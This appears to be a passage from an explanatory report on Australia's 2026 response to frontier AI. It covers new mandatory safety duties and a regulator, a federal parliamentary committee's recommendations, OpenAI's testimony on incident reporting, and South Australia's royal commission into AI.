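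On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding safety and security duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, which raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) had expected legislation for broader AI standards to reach Parliament in early 2027. A single break-in at a health portal seems to have moved ministers more than figures on thousands of home loans did. The government responded much faster than it had on broker pay, where the law came almost three years after ASIC's review.

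The opposition proposed a federal parliamentary inquiry into AI, and both main parties supported it. Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, with a deadline of 30 November (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). AI companies can't threaten politicians with lost votes as the mortgage brokers could, but they can offer investment.

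Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the committee gave the government early advice to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. The committee also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the June breach. Mandatory reporting would put OpenAI at little competitive disadvantage if every rival had to report too.

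The committee delivered its final report by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It backed the proposed safety regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. None of the recommendations is law yet. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* adds that the committee wanted both more investment in data centres and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. These aims are in tension, because a developer that dislikes the conditions can train its models in another country.

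South Australia has set up the country's first royal commission into AI. Its chair is Iain Ross, an economist and former Federal Court judge. The other commissioners are Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, and Kate Pounder, a former head of Australia's technology trade body who has also worked with OpenAI. Their subjects include education, employment, public services and regulation (Department of the Premier and Cabinet, 2026). The final report is due by 1 July 2027.

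This royal commission will have a different focus from Hayne's. Wright and Guma (2026), of the law firm Gadens, explain that its job is to propose future policies, not to examine past conduct from a legal point of view. A Hayne-style inquiry into AI would need developers' private messages about safety and competition, and most of those are probably in California, where a South Australian summons has little force.
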